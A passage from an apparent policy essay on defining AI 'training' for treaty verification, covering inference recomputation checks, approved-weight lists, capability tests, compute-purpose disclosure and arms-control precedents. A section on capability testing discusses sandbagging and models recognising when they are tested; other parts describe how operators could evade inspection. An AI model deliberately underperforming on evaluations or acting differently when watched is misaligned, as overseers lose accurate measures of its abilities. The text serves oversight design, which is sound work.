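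2. The operator stores the records and gives inspectors their hashes, so it can't alter a record later without detection.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. A separate cluster runs the approved weights and code on each recorded request and compares the result with the recorded answer.

If inspectors recheck a share f of all jobs, and an operator hides m forbidden jobs among them, the chance that every forbidden job escapes is

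(1 − f)ᵐ

If inspectors recheck one job in a thousand, an operator has a 37% chance of hiding all of 1,000 forbidden jobs and a 0.7% chance of hiding all of 5,000. Suppose the code limits each job to 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the amount a million-token conversation with the Qwen flagship takes. The operator would need about 53,000 forbidden jobs to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP, and the chance of hiding them all would be less than one in 10²². Even if rechecking a job took ten times as much computation as running it, the checks would use only about 1% of the data centre's capacity.

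These odds depend on an honest job giving exactly the same result each time it is run. Thinking Machines Lab reports that making its training calculations repeatable reduces their speed by about 5%, but a single unpredictable component or a software update can still make the results differ. If inspectors tolerate small differences to avoid false alarms, an operator could hide some small changes to the weights.

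Plan A adds physical limits in case the checks miss something. It would remove the fast network that carries gradients between racks of chips and restrict the remaining one. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. Methods that compress updates and send them less often would be faster, but few researchers have tested them on very large models.

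Much of this equipment is still at an early stage. MIRI lists prototype network taps by two groups, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, judges output recomputation "probably workable" on short notice. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and reopening them once the tools are ready.

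### Adapters, merges, test-time updates and memory files

An approved list avoids most arguments about what counts as a model's weights. If a customer uses an unlisted adapter, the operator has broken the rule, no matter who trained the adapter or how little compute it took. Pointing to the unchanged base model wouldn't help the operator, because rerunning the request would generally reveal the adapter. To keep out soft prompts and trained caches, the approved code should accept only ordinary tokens and compute every cache itself.

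A merged model is also off the list, even though merging involves no training. Inspectors can stop somebody from running it without tracing the models it was merged from, though the body that approves new entries would want to trace them. A compressed copy of an approved model would need its own entry too, unless the treaty also approved the conversion program. MeZO and evolution strategies fail the check because they run altered weights, so inspectors don't have to look for a backward pass.

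Whether a test-time update is allowed would depend on what the approved code does. Serving a Qwen model would be allowed, because a rerun reproduces the changes to its fast weights. A TTT-Discover run would be forbidden if the reviewers had not approved code that trains an adapter. TTT-E2E would be harder for them to judge, because it takes gradient steps as it reads a document. If they approved its code, this training would count as lawful inference. Reviewers would therefore still have to decide what counts as training when they chose which code to approve.

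Reviewers could make that decision easier by limiting the data and computation needed to reproduce any output. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes. To reproduce one step in the middle of a large training run, an inspector would also need the current weights and optimizer state, which might take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times as much. A data limit between those two sizes would rule out ordinary large-scale training without requiring a definition of training.

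Small updates would still fit under such a limit, including a 13-number adapter or the record of a whole MeZO run. Rebuilding a 66-billion-weight model from that record would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a long conversation takes, if each of 20,000 steps needed eight operations per weight. The size limit therefore has to be combined with the list of approved code.

Memory files pass the check because saved notes are text, and an inspector who includes them in the request will get the same answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal hosted by MIRI, describes equipment that could also check for approved scaffolds. A list of approved scaffolds would stop an agent from rewriting its own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But the agent could still learn through its notes unless inspectors approved every new note too.

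An operator could also have an approved model write training material for an illegal run hidden on undeclared chips. The monitored data centre would then perform only lawful inference. This would work better for distillation than for reinforcement learning, which needs new attempts from the model being trained as it changes.

### What the list would block

The main drawback of an approved list is that it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as dangerous fine-tuning. If one reviewer could check a modified model in a working day, twenty reviewers would need about 18 years to check the 80,000 Llama variants on Hugging Face alone. Cursor would need approval for every update. A developer that found a dangerous fault in its model could not serve a corrected version until the treaty body had listed it.

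Two changes would reduce this burden. The treaty could exempt small clusters, as the MIRI draft does. A company could then train and run an adapter on its own chips, but could not offer it to millions of customers from a monitored data centre. The treaty could also approve a modified model automatically if its total post-training compute was low enough. But inspectors would need to know which workloads count towards that total, which the list of approved weights was meant to make unnecessary.

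In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into proving that chips run only permitted inference. She does not argue that this work is useless or that researchers should switch to training verification, which she defines as checking that training follows agreed restrictions, such as a FLOP limit. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, whereas inference-only verification would support a complete pause.

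Her warning matters for agreements like the MIRI draft, which permits training runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors with a list of finished models could not tell whether a permitted run had stayed within its limit. Plan A would face the same problem once it allowed training again. An approved list is therefore a good rule for data centres that should do no training, but the treaty needs a definition of training for the rest.

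### Testing capability before and after

A capability test would classify a workload by the resulting change in a model's capability. The case for such a test has grown stronger as training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines slowing AI development by when AIs pass a specified level of capability.

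If the treaty defined training by change in capability, inspectors would give a system an agreed set of tests, let the workload run, and repeat the tests under the same conditions. The workload would count as training if the score rose by more than an agreed margin. The Darwin Gödel Machine would count, even though its weights stayed fixed. Rounding a model's weights would not normally count. In principle, this definition matches the treaty's purpose better than any other.

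In practice, inspectors would first have to separate real improvements from luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions and each test has n different questions, the standard error of the change is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 500 questions per test and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 3.2 percentage points, so a rise has to exceed about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a one-point rise takes about 19,000 questions per test. Using the same questions in both tests usually reduces the noise, but a developer might train on them before the second test.

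A margin also gives developers a reason to improve a model in small steps. Ten updates worth one point each would all stay within a six-point margin but together add ten points. Inspectors should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference model rather than the previous version. Chance can also push an update over the margin when capability hasn't changed. If a service made 1,750 updates a year that left capability unchanged, and each had a 2.5% chance of exceeding the margin, inspectors would wrongly classify about 44 of them as training.

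Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is much less noisy than test scores. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Developers can average perplexity over millions of tokens, and it doesn't depend on a scaffold. But it would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, since a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

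### Scaffolds, sandbagging and late verdicts

Test scores also depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If inspectors used one standard harness, they would miss improvements that appear only with another. If they used the best harness available, a model's score could rise because someone else had published a better one, even if the model's owner had run no workload. The treaty would then have to specify whose act counted as training.

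A model may also underperform on purpose when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. In a before-and-after test, the operator has a motive to encourage this, because a low second score makes the workload look harmless. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) says that people overseeing AI would like to know when a model sandbags, and proposes training a separate AI to help answer such questions. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra could tell about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. Recognising a test isn't the same as sandbagging, but a model that recognises tests could behave differently in them.

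The most serious problem with defining training by change in capability is that inspectors can confirm a violation only after it has happened. By then the more capable model exists, and somebody may have copied it. Operators also can't know for certain whether a planned run will break the rule. Testing during the run would help. If inspectors tested a model after every 10²² FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ would have a hundred checks, and they could stop it after any of them. But the requirement to test would have to apply before any improvement appeared, so the treaty would still need a definition based on something other than capability.

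A capability test can also miss dangerous changes. Removing a model's safety training might not change its scores, and a model could learn about weapons while the agreed tests covered only mathematics and programming. Such a test would work better for deciding whether to restrict a particular model than for defining training.

### Classifying compute by its purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes classifying a workload by whether it advances AI capabilities, without waiting to measure the result. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours and details such as the user, the model and the data. For inference, the log would also record whether the outputs feed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities. The company would publish each category's share, perhaps every two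 weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

Capabilities compute means any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. It includes training more capable AIs, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and internal inference that supports any of these. Reinforcement-learning attempts that an operator might describe as inference would count, and so would customer conversations that a company trains on, even if it paraphrases them first. A laboratory's large prompt-optimization run would probably count too, even though it changes no weights.

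Dean and Larsen concede that "it’s hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use compute from the non-capabilities category to make large capability gains. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity perfectly. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

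Westover and Sheffield reject counting everything an AI company does, though they acknowledge that this would be simple, effective and hard to evade. Their reasons are that companies could not use the rest of their compute for safety research, and that outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if the boundary proves too hard to judge. An advertising model like GEM might depend on the product development exemption.

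In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up stronger rules.

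A company under such a cap would want to label capabilities work as something else. To discourage this, Dean and Larsen would have it describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the non-capabilities compute belonged to mislabelled projects, the chance that at least one appeared in the sample would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

If only 1% did, the chance would be 26%. Either way, the description would have to be honest enough for a reader to notice the mistake. Dean and Larsen warn that mislabelling can happen without deliberate deception, and a company could also move work to computers outside the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs verified disclosures, because a cheat could otherwise use computers that nobody effectively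 monitors.

This kind of classification suits a national regulator that can see a company's code and punish false reports. Rival governments would find it harder to agree on, because an inspector would have to judge what each experiment was for while the operator tried to protect its research secrets. They could still use the log, especially the entry showing whether inference feeds into training, because inspectors would need that information to count generated data towards a run.

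The table compares the five definitions on the four questions from the beginning. Only some of the definitions need a separate FLOP limit.

| Definition | Which cases do the words cover? | Does coverage follow capability? | What role does compute play? | Could an inspector establish the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | Any change to the weights, including rounding and merging, but not prompts or scaffolds | Partly: misses better scaffolds | A FLOP limit exempts small runs | Yes for a declared fixed model, but not for hidden copies |
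| Operation, such as a backward pass | Most training, including adapters, but not evolution strategies | Partly: includes studies that leave the model unchanged | A FLOP limit exempts small runs | Usually only with access to the program |
| Persistence | Changes that somebody saves | Partly: misses gains kept as text or code | A FLOP limit works only with a rule for adding up sessions | Yes for saved versions, but nobody can prove deletion |
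| Approved weights | Any unlisted model or code, but not notes or prompts | Poorly: blocks harmless fine-tuning and permits learning from notes | None, unless small clusters are exempt | Yes on monitored chips, once recomputation is ready |
| Capability | Anything that raises a test score, including a better scaffold | Closely in principle, but only for skills in the tests | None: a tiny run can count | Only afterwards, and only if the model does its best |

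## How arms control treaties define what they ban

No government has yet tried any of these definitions in an AI treaty, but weapons treaties have relied on similar ones for decades. Their drafters have used numerical limits, undefined terms, functional tests, statements of purpose and lists of visible features. The later disputes over these treaties show which methods might work for computation.

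### A 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. MIRI cites it as a precedent for putting a numerical limit in a treaty. Both governments understood the unit, but neither could easily measure the other's explosions. According to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk, arguments over Soviet cheating still held up the treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan administration.

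Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from the magnitude m of the shock waves it sends through the ground. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, a common formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

and for the American site in Nevada it is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

The formulas differ mainly because the hotter rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. An explosion of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.1 in Kazakhstan and 5.7 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would estimate about 470 kilotons and might report a serious violation that never happened.

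The two governments eased this dispute by each letting the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site in 1988, and by agreeing in 1990 on rules for measuring large tests at close range. The treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after they signed it.

The difficulty with a limit on FLOP is deciding what to count. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, including the model's attempts raised the total from 6 × 10²² to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a bigger difference than the one between the two seismic formulas. Governments could adapt the 1988 remedy: before an AI treaty took effect, each could carry out a training run of known size and let the other's inspectors estimate the total. Any disagreement about the counting rules would then come up before either government had accused the other of cheating.

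### Banning "any other nuclear explosion"

Negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recounts that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States wanting seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed such inspections.

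The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 closed this gap by banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define an explosion. According to *Article I*, a US analysis of the treaty's opening article, the United States decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The words "any other" prevent a country from testing a weapon and calling it a peaceful explosion. China wanted to keep the right to peaceful explosions but gave it up in return for a provision that a later conference may consider allowing them, though only by consensus.

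The negotiators had other options. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reports that the United States at one point wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to allow themselves tests of up to 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms). China, which feared it lacked the technology for such small tests, proposed banning any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". In 1995 the Pentagon pressed for tests of up to 500 tons. On 10 August that year France stopped pushing for a threshold, and the next day President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

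A test can split some atoms and still count as zero yield. In a chain reaction, each fission causes an average of k further fissions. If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after about ten fissions for each one that started it. If k is 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation alone. The United States interprets the treaty as banning tests in which k exceeds 1 and the reaction sustains itself. That interpretation allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives but keep k below 1.

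The US analysis gives an illustrative list of other activities that remain legal, including computer modelling, research reactors and experiments that use lasers to fuse millimetre-sized pellets of fuel. Negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, because it would be unnecessary, too difficult to define and too costly to verify. The United States also opposed such a ban because it wanted to stay ready to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

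### Accusations about very small tests

The zero-yield standard is clear but hard to check. In May 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to it. The following month, senior advisers to the treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2019), responded to such reports by stressing that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding.

In February 2026, a US official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. NDTV's *China Conducted Nuclear Tests A Week After Galwan Clash In 2020* quotes him as saying that China had prepared tests in the "hundreds of tons" and hidden its activities by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a second official cites a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station 720 kilometres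 away and sees very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. China called the charge "entirely unfounded".

The CTBTO (2026) said its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these were far smaller, so it could not determine their cause. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test below the network's threshold, a test that its analysts missed, or no test at all.

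The accusation is physically possible, but the signal doesn't prove it. By a rough calculation, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes if the Kazakhstan formula holds for such weak signals, which is doubtful. Decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of up to about 70, so a test of nearly 400 tonnes might have left the same signal.

This dispute is about evidence, since all three governments accept that a 400-tonne test would break the ban. The treaty text has proved clearer than the word "testing" alone. When President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War in 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, some people thought he meant explosions and others missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that a different department tests the weapons, all the time and in many ways. On 30 September 2026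 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 179 ratifications, but the United States and China have not ratified the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026) and says it would respond in proportion if another country tested a nuclear weapon.

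An AI treaty could also leave "training" undefined and rely on a shared understanding. Negotiators could do this with explosions because physics sets a boundary, at k = 1, that doesn't depend on who built the device. Neural networks have no such boundary between training and inference. The Qwen layers that rewrite a matrix at every token could reasonably be classed as either, and each government would choose the reading that suited its own companies. Negotiators of an AI treaty could still copy the practice of listing permitted activities. If each side announced before signing that it would continue to compress models, serve models with fast weights and study gradients, the other would have to object then or accept those activities.

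### Testing other missiles "in an ABM mode"

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only small defences against each other's long-range missiles. Both also had air defences, which the treaty did not limit, and either might have upgraded these to stop long-range missiles. Article VI therefore banned giving other systems that ability and banned testing them "in an ABM mode".

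The treaty doesn't explain this phrase. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records that the United States gave its own interpretation in April 1972. Under it, an interceptor would count if, for example, a country tested it against a target that flew like a strategic missile, or flew it higher than air defence would need. The Soviet Union did not agree to this interpretation. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says the United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance, mostly in cases where it was unclear whether the treaty had been broken. One complaint concerned an air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests.

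In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode" through the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that handled questions about the treaty. The *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* lists the events that count as a test. An attempted interception counts whether or not it succeeds. The statement exempts radars used for early warning, for tracking objects in space and for taking measurements at test ranges. Parts of the definition are circular, because an ABM launcher has been tested if it has launched an ABM interceptor, and an ABM interceptor has been tested if it was launched from an ABM launcher under the guidance of an ABM radar. The governments left interceptors that could find their targets without such a radar for later talks. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) had to add another rule, against running air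 defences at a test range during missile tests there.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, and by the 1990s these defences had become the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States and the Soviet Union had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic in 1972. By that standard, a defence against China's CSS-2 missile, which had a range of 3,500 kilometres, could violate the treaty even though it might be of little use against modern strategic missiles.

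The United States and Russia tried to solve this with figures. Ignoring air resistance, the lowest speed v that carries a missile a distance d is given by

v² = 2gRs / (1 + s), where s = sin(d / 2R)

with R the Earth's radius, g the acceleration due to gravity and the angle in radians. This works out at about 3.5 kilometres a second for 1,400 kilometres, 5.2 for 3,500 and 7.2 for 10,000. A limit of 5 kilometres a second on target missiles therefore separates the CSS-2 from modern strategic missiles fairly well.

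The United States wanted to limit only what a defence had demonstrated in tests. Russia feared that a fast interceptor could threaten its missiles even if nobody had ever tested it against one, so it wanted to limit the interceptors too. The two sides signed a compromise in September 1997:

| | First US proposal | Russian proposal | Slower interceptors, 1997 | Faster interceptors, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
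| Fastest target in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| If a system meets the figures | Legal | Legal | Legal | Each country decides for itself |

The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) gives a clear rule only for slower systems. It declares that a system within its three numerical limits has not been tested in an ABM mode, but it leaves the 1978 definition of that phrase unchanged for everything else. That definition would still have applied to the Navy's proposed interceptors, at 4 to 4.8 kilometres a second. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

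There was a separate dispute over whether the treaty covered new technology. The treaty described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and a side statement left systems "based on other physical principles" for later discussion. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which was planning defences with space-based lasers, argued that the ban on testing space-based systems covered only the technology of 1972. Many members of Congress and former negotiators disagreed. An AI treaty that defined parameters by giving weights and biases as examples would be open to the same argument about whatever came after neural networks.

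The 1997 figures for slower systems are a useful model for a safe harbour, a set of limits within which nobody has to argue about the definition. An AI treaty could declare that a service is not training if it runs registered weights, resets every changed number between conversations and keeps each conversation below 10¹⁸ FLOP. Inspectors would examine only the services outside those limits.

But figures of this kind would go out of date faster than missile speeds, because the link between a missile's speed and its range comes from gravity and doesn't change. War on the Rocks points out that more efficient algorithms change what a given amount of computing can produce, even if every developer obeys the limit. Russia's objection also applies to AI, because a model may have dangerous abilities that no test has yet revealed.

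### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

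Banning chlorine would be impractical because water companies and factories use it in enormous quantities, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon. The treaty's inspectors concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018. Chlorine's absence from the treaty's lists of banned chemicals would not have been a defense.

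The treaty does list chemicals in schedules, but these determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, and a plant must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them in a year.

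The parties can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. A government proposes a change, and if the executive council recommends it, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, all the parties decide together. An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if even one party votes against it, and governments still have to ratify one that passes.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules after somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018. No schedule listed the Novichoks, but possessing one as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

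Defining a weapon by its purpose also causes disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and the gas killed more than 120 hostages. The parties argued for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 a majority of those voting decided, over Russia's objections, that it did not cover spraying them.

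A broad definition with an amendable list would suit an AI treaty well. If the definition covered any optimization of stored numbers, a new method would be covered even before the annex listed it. The treaty would need that protection because AI methods can change a lot in 27 months. GEPA, TinyLoRA, TTT-Discover and the large-scale use of evolution strategies all appeared within a shorter period. Scher and colleagues would let the parties to an agreement change its thresholds after it takes effect, and they argue that it can respond fastest if few governments have to approve a change.

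That speed can provoke political opposition. The Clinton administration at first called the missile-defence talks a clarification that needed no Senate vote, but Congress insisted on one, partly because many members objected to what the administration was negotiating. An AI treaty should therefore specify which items the technical body may change and by how much. For example, it could let the body add a training method to the annex at once, but require a vote of the parties to remove one or raise a threshold.

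The purpose test is harder to apply to computation. A tonne of sarin has no peaceful use, but almost any large quantity of computation could have one. The same multiplications answer customers' questions and generate training data, and the operator may decide months later to train on the answers. The condition about types and quantities would still help. If an operator said it was generating text to test a chatbot, an inspector could accept a million answers but question a trillion tokens. The inspector would still need the operator's records, because a data centre has no physical feature, like a bomb casing, that shows what the work was for.

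### Missiles defined by range and launch mode

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 defined the missiles it banned almost entirely by type, range and launch platform rather than by purpose. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The same missile was legal if launched from a ship or an aircraft. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

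The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift". Drones of the time also matched this description, but they were generally unarmed, and the ban covered only vehicles that delivered weapons. The United States later armed drones such as the Reaper, which takes off from the ground and has a range of about 1,850 kilometres. Russia argued that these drones met the definition. The United States replied that, unlike missiles, drones return and fly again, which was a sensible distinction but not part of the treaty's definition.

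Some released language models are in a similar position to the drones. Someone defining gradient-based training probably wouldn't have Gated DeltaNet in mind, but its layers match the description step by step. The drone dispute suggests that drafters should ask what harmless products might share each feature in a definition, and write down the distinction that everybody takes for granted.

A different dispute ended the treaty when the United States withdrew in 2019. It had accused Russia of flying a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres, while Russia said the missile's range was 480. Nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. According to US intelligence, Russia developed a mobile missile with a banned range by first flying it a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one.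 A developer could split reinforcement learning between two sites in the same way, which is another reason to count attempts and training together.

Inspectors had more success with missiles they could examine. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons.

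Inspectors can also observe some features of a data centre, such as the number of chips, the power it draws and the speed of the connections between racks. But these features show only what the data centre could do, and an operator can change what it is doing by loading another program. The Soviet Union could not have changed the neutrons an SS-20 emitted without removing its warheads, whereas a developer could switch from Adam to MeZO and still train the model without the backward passes that inspectors were looking for.

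Closer inspection would also reveal more secrets. War on the Rocks compares missile silos, which satellites can see, with fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of commercial secrets. It places AI data centres between the two. An inspector who studied a training run closely enough to check its size might also learn how the laboratory organises its work and how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis. The neutron detector let inspectors identify the missile without seeing the warheads. A similar device for AI would have to confirm how much training had taken place without revealing the model, the data or the method, and nobody has yet shown that this would work against a government determined to cheat.
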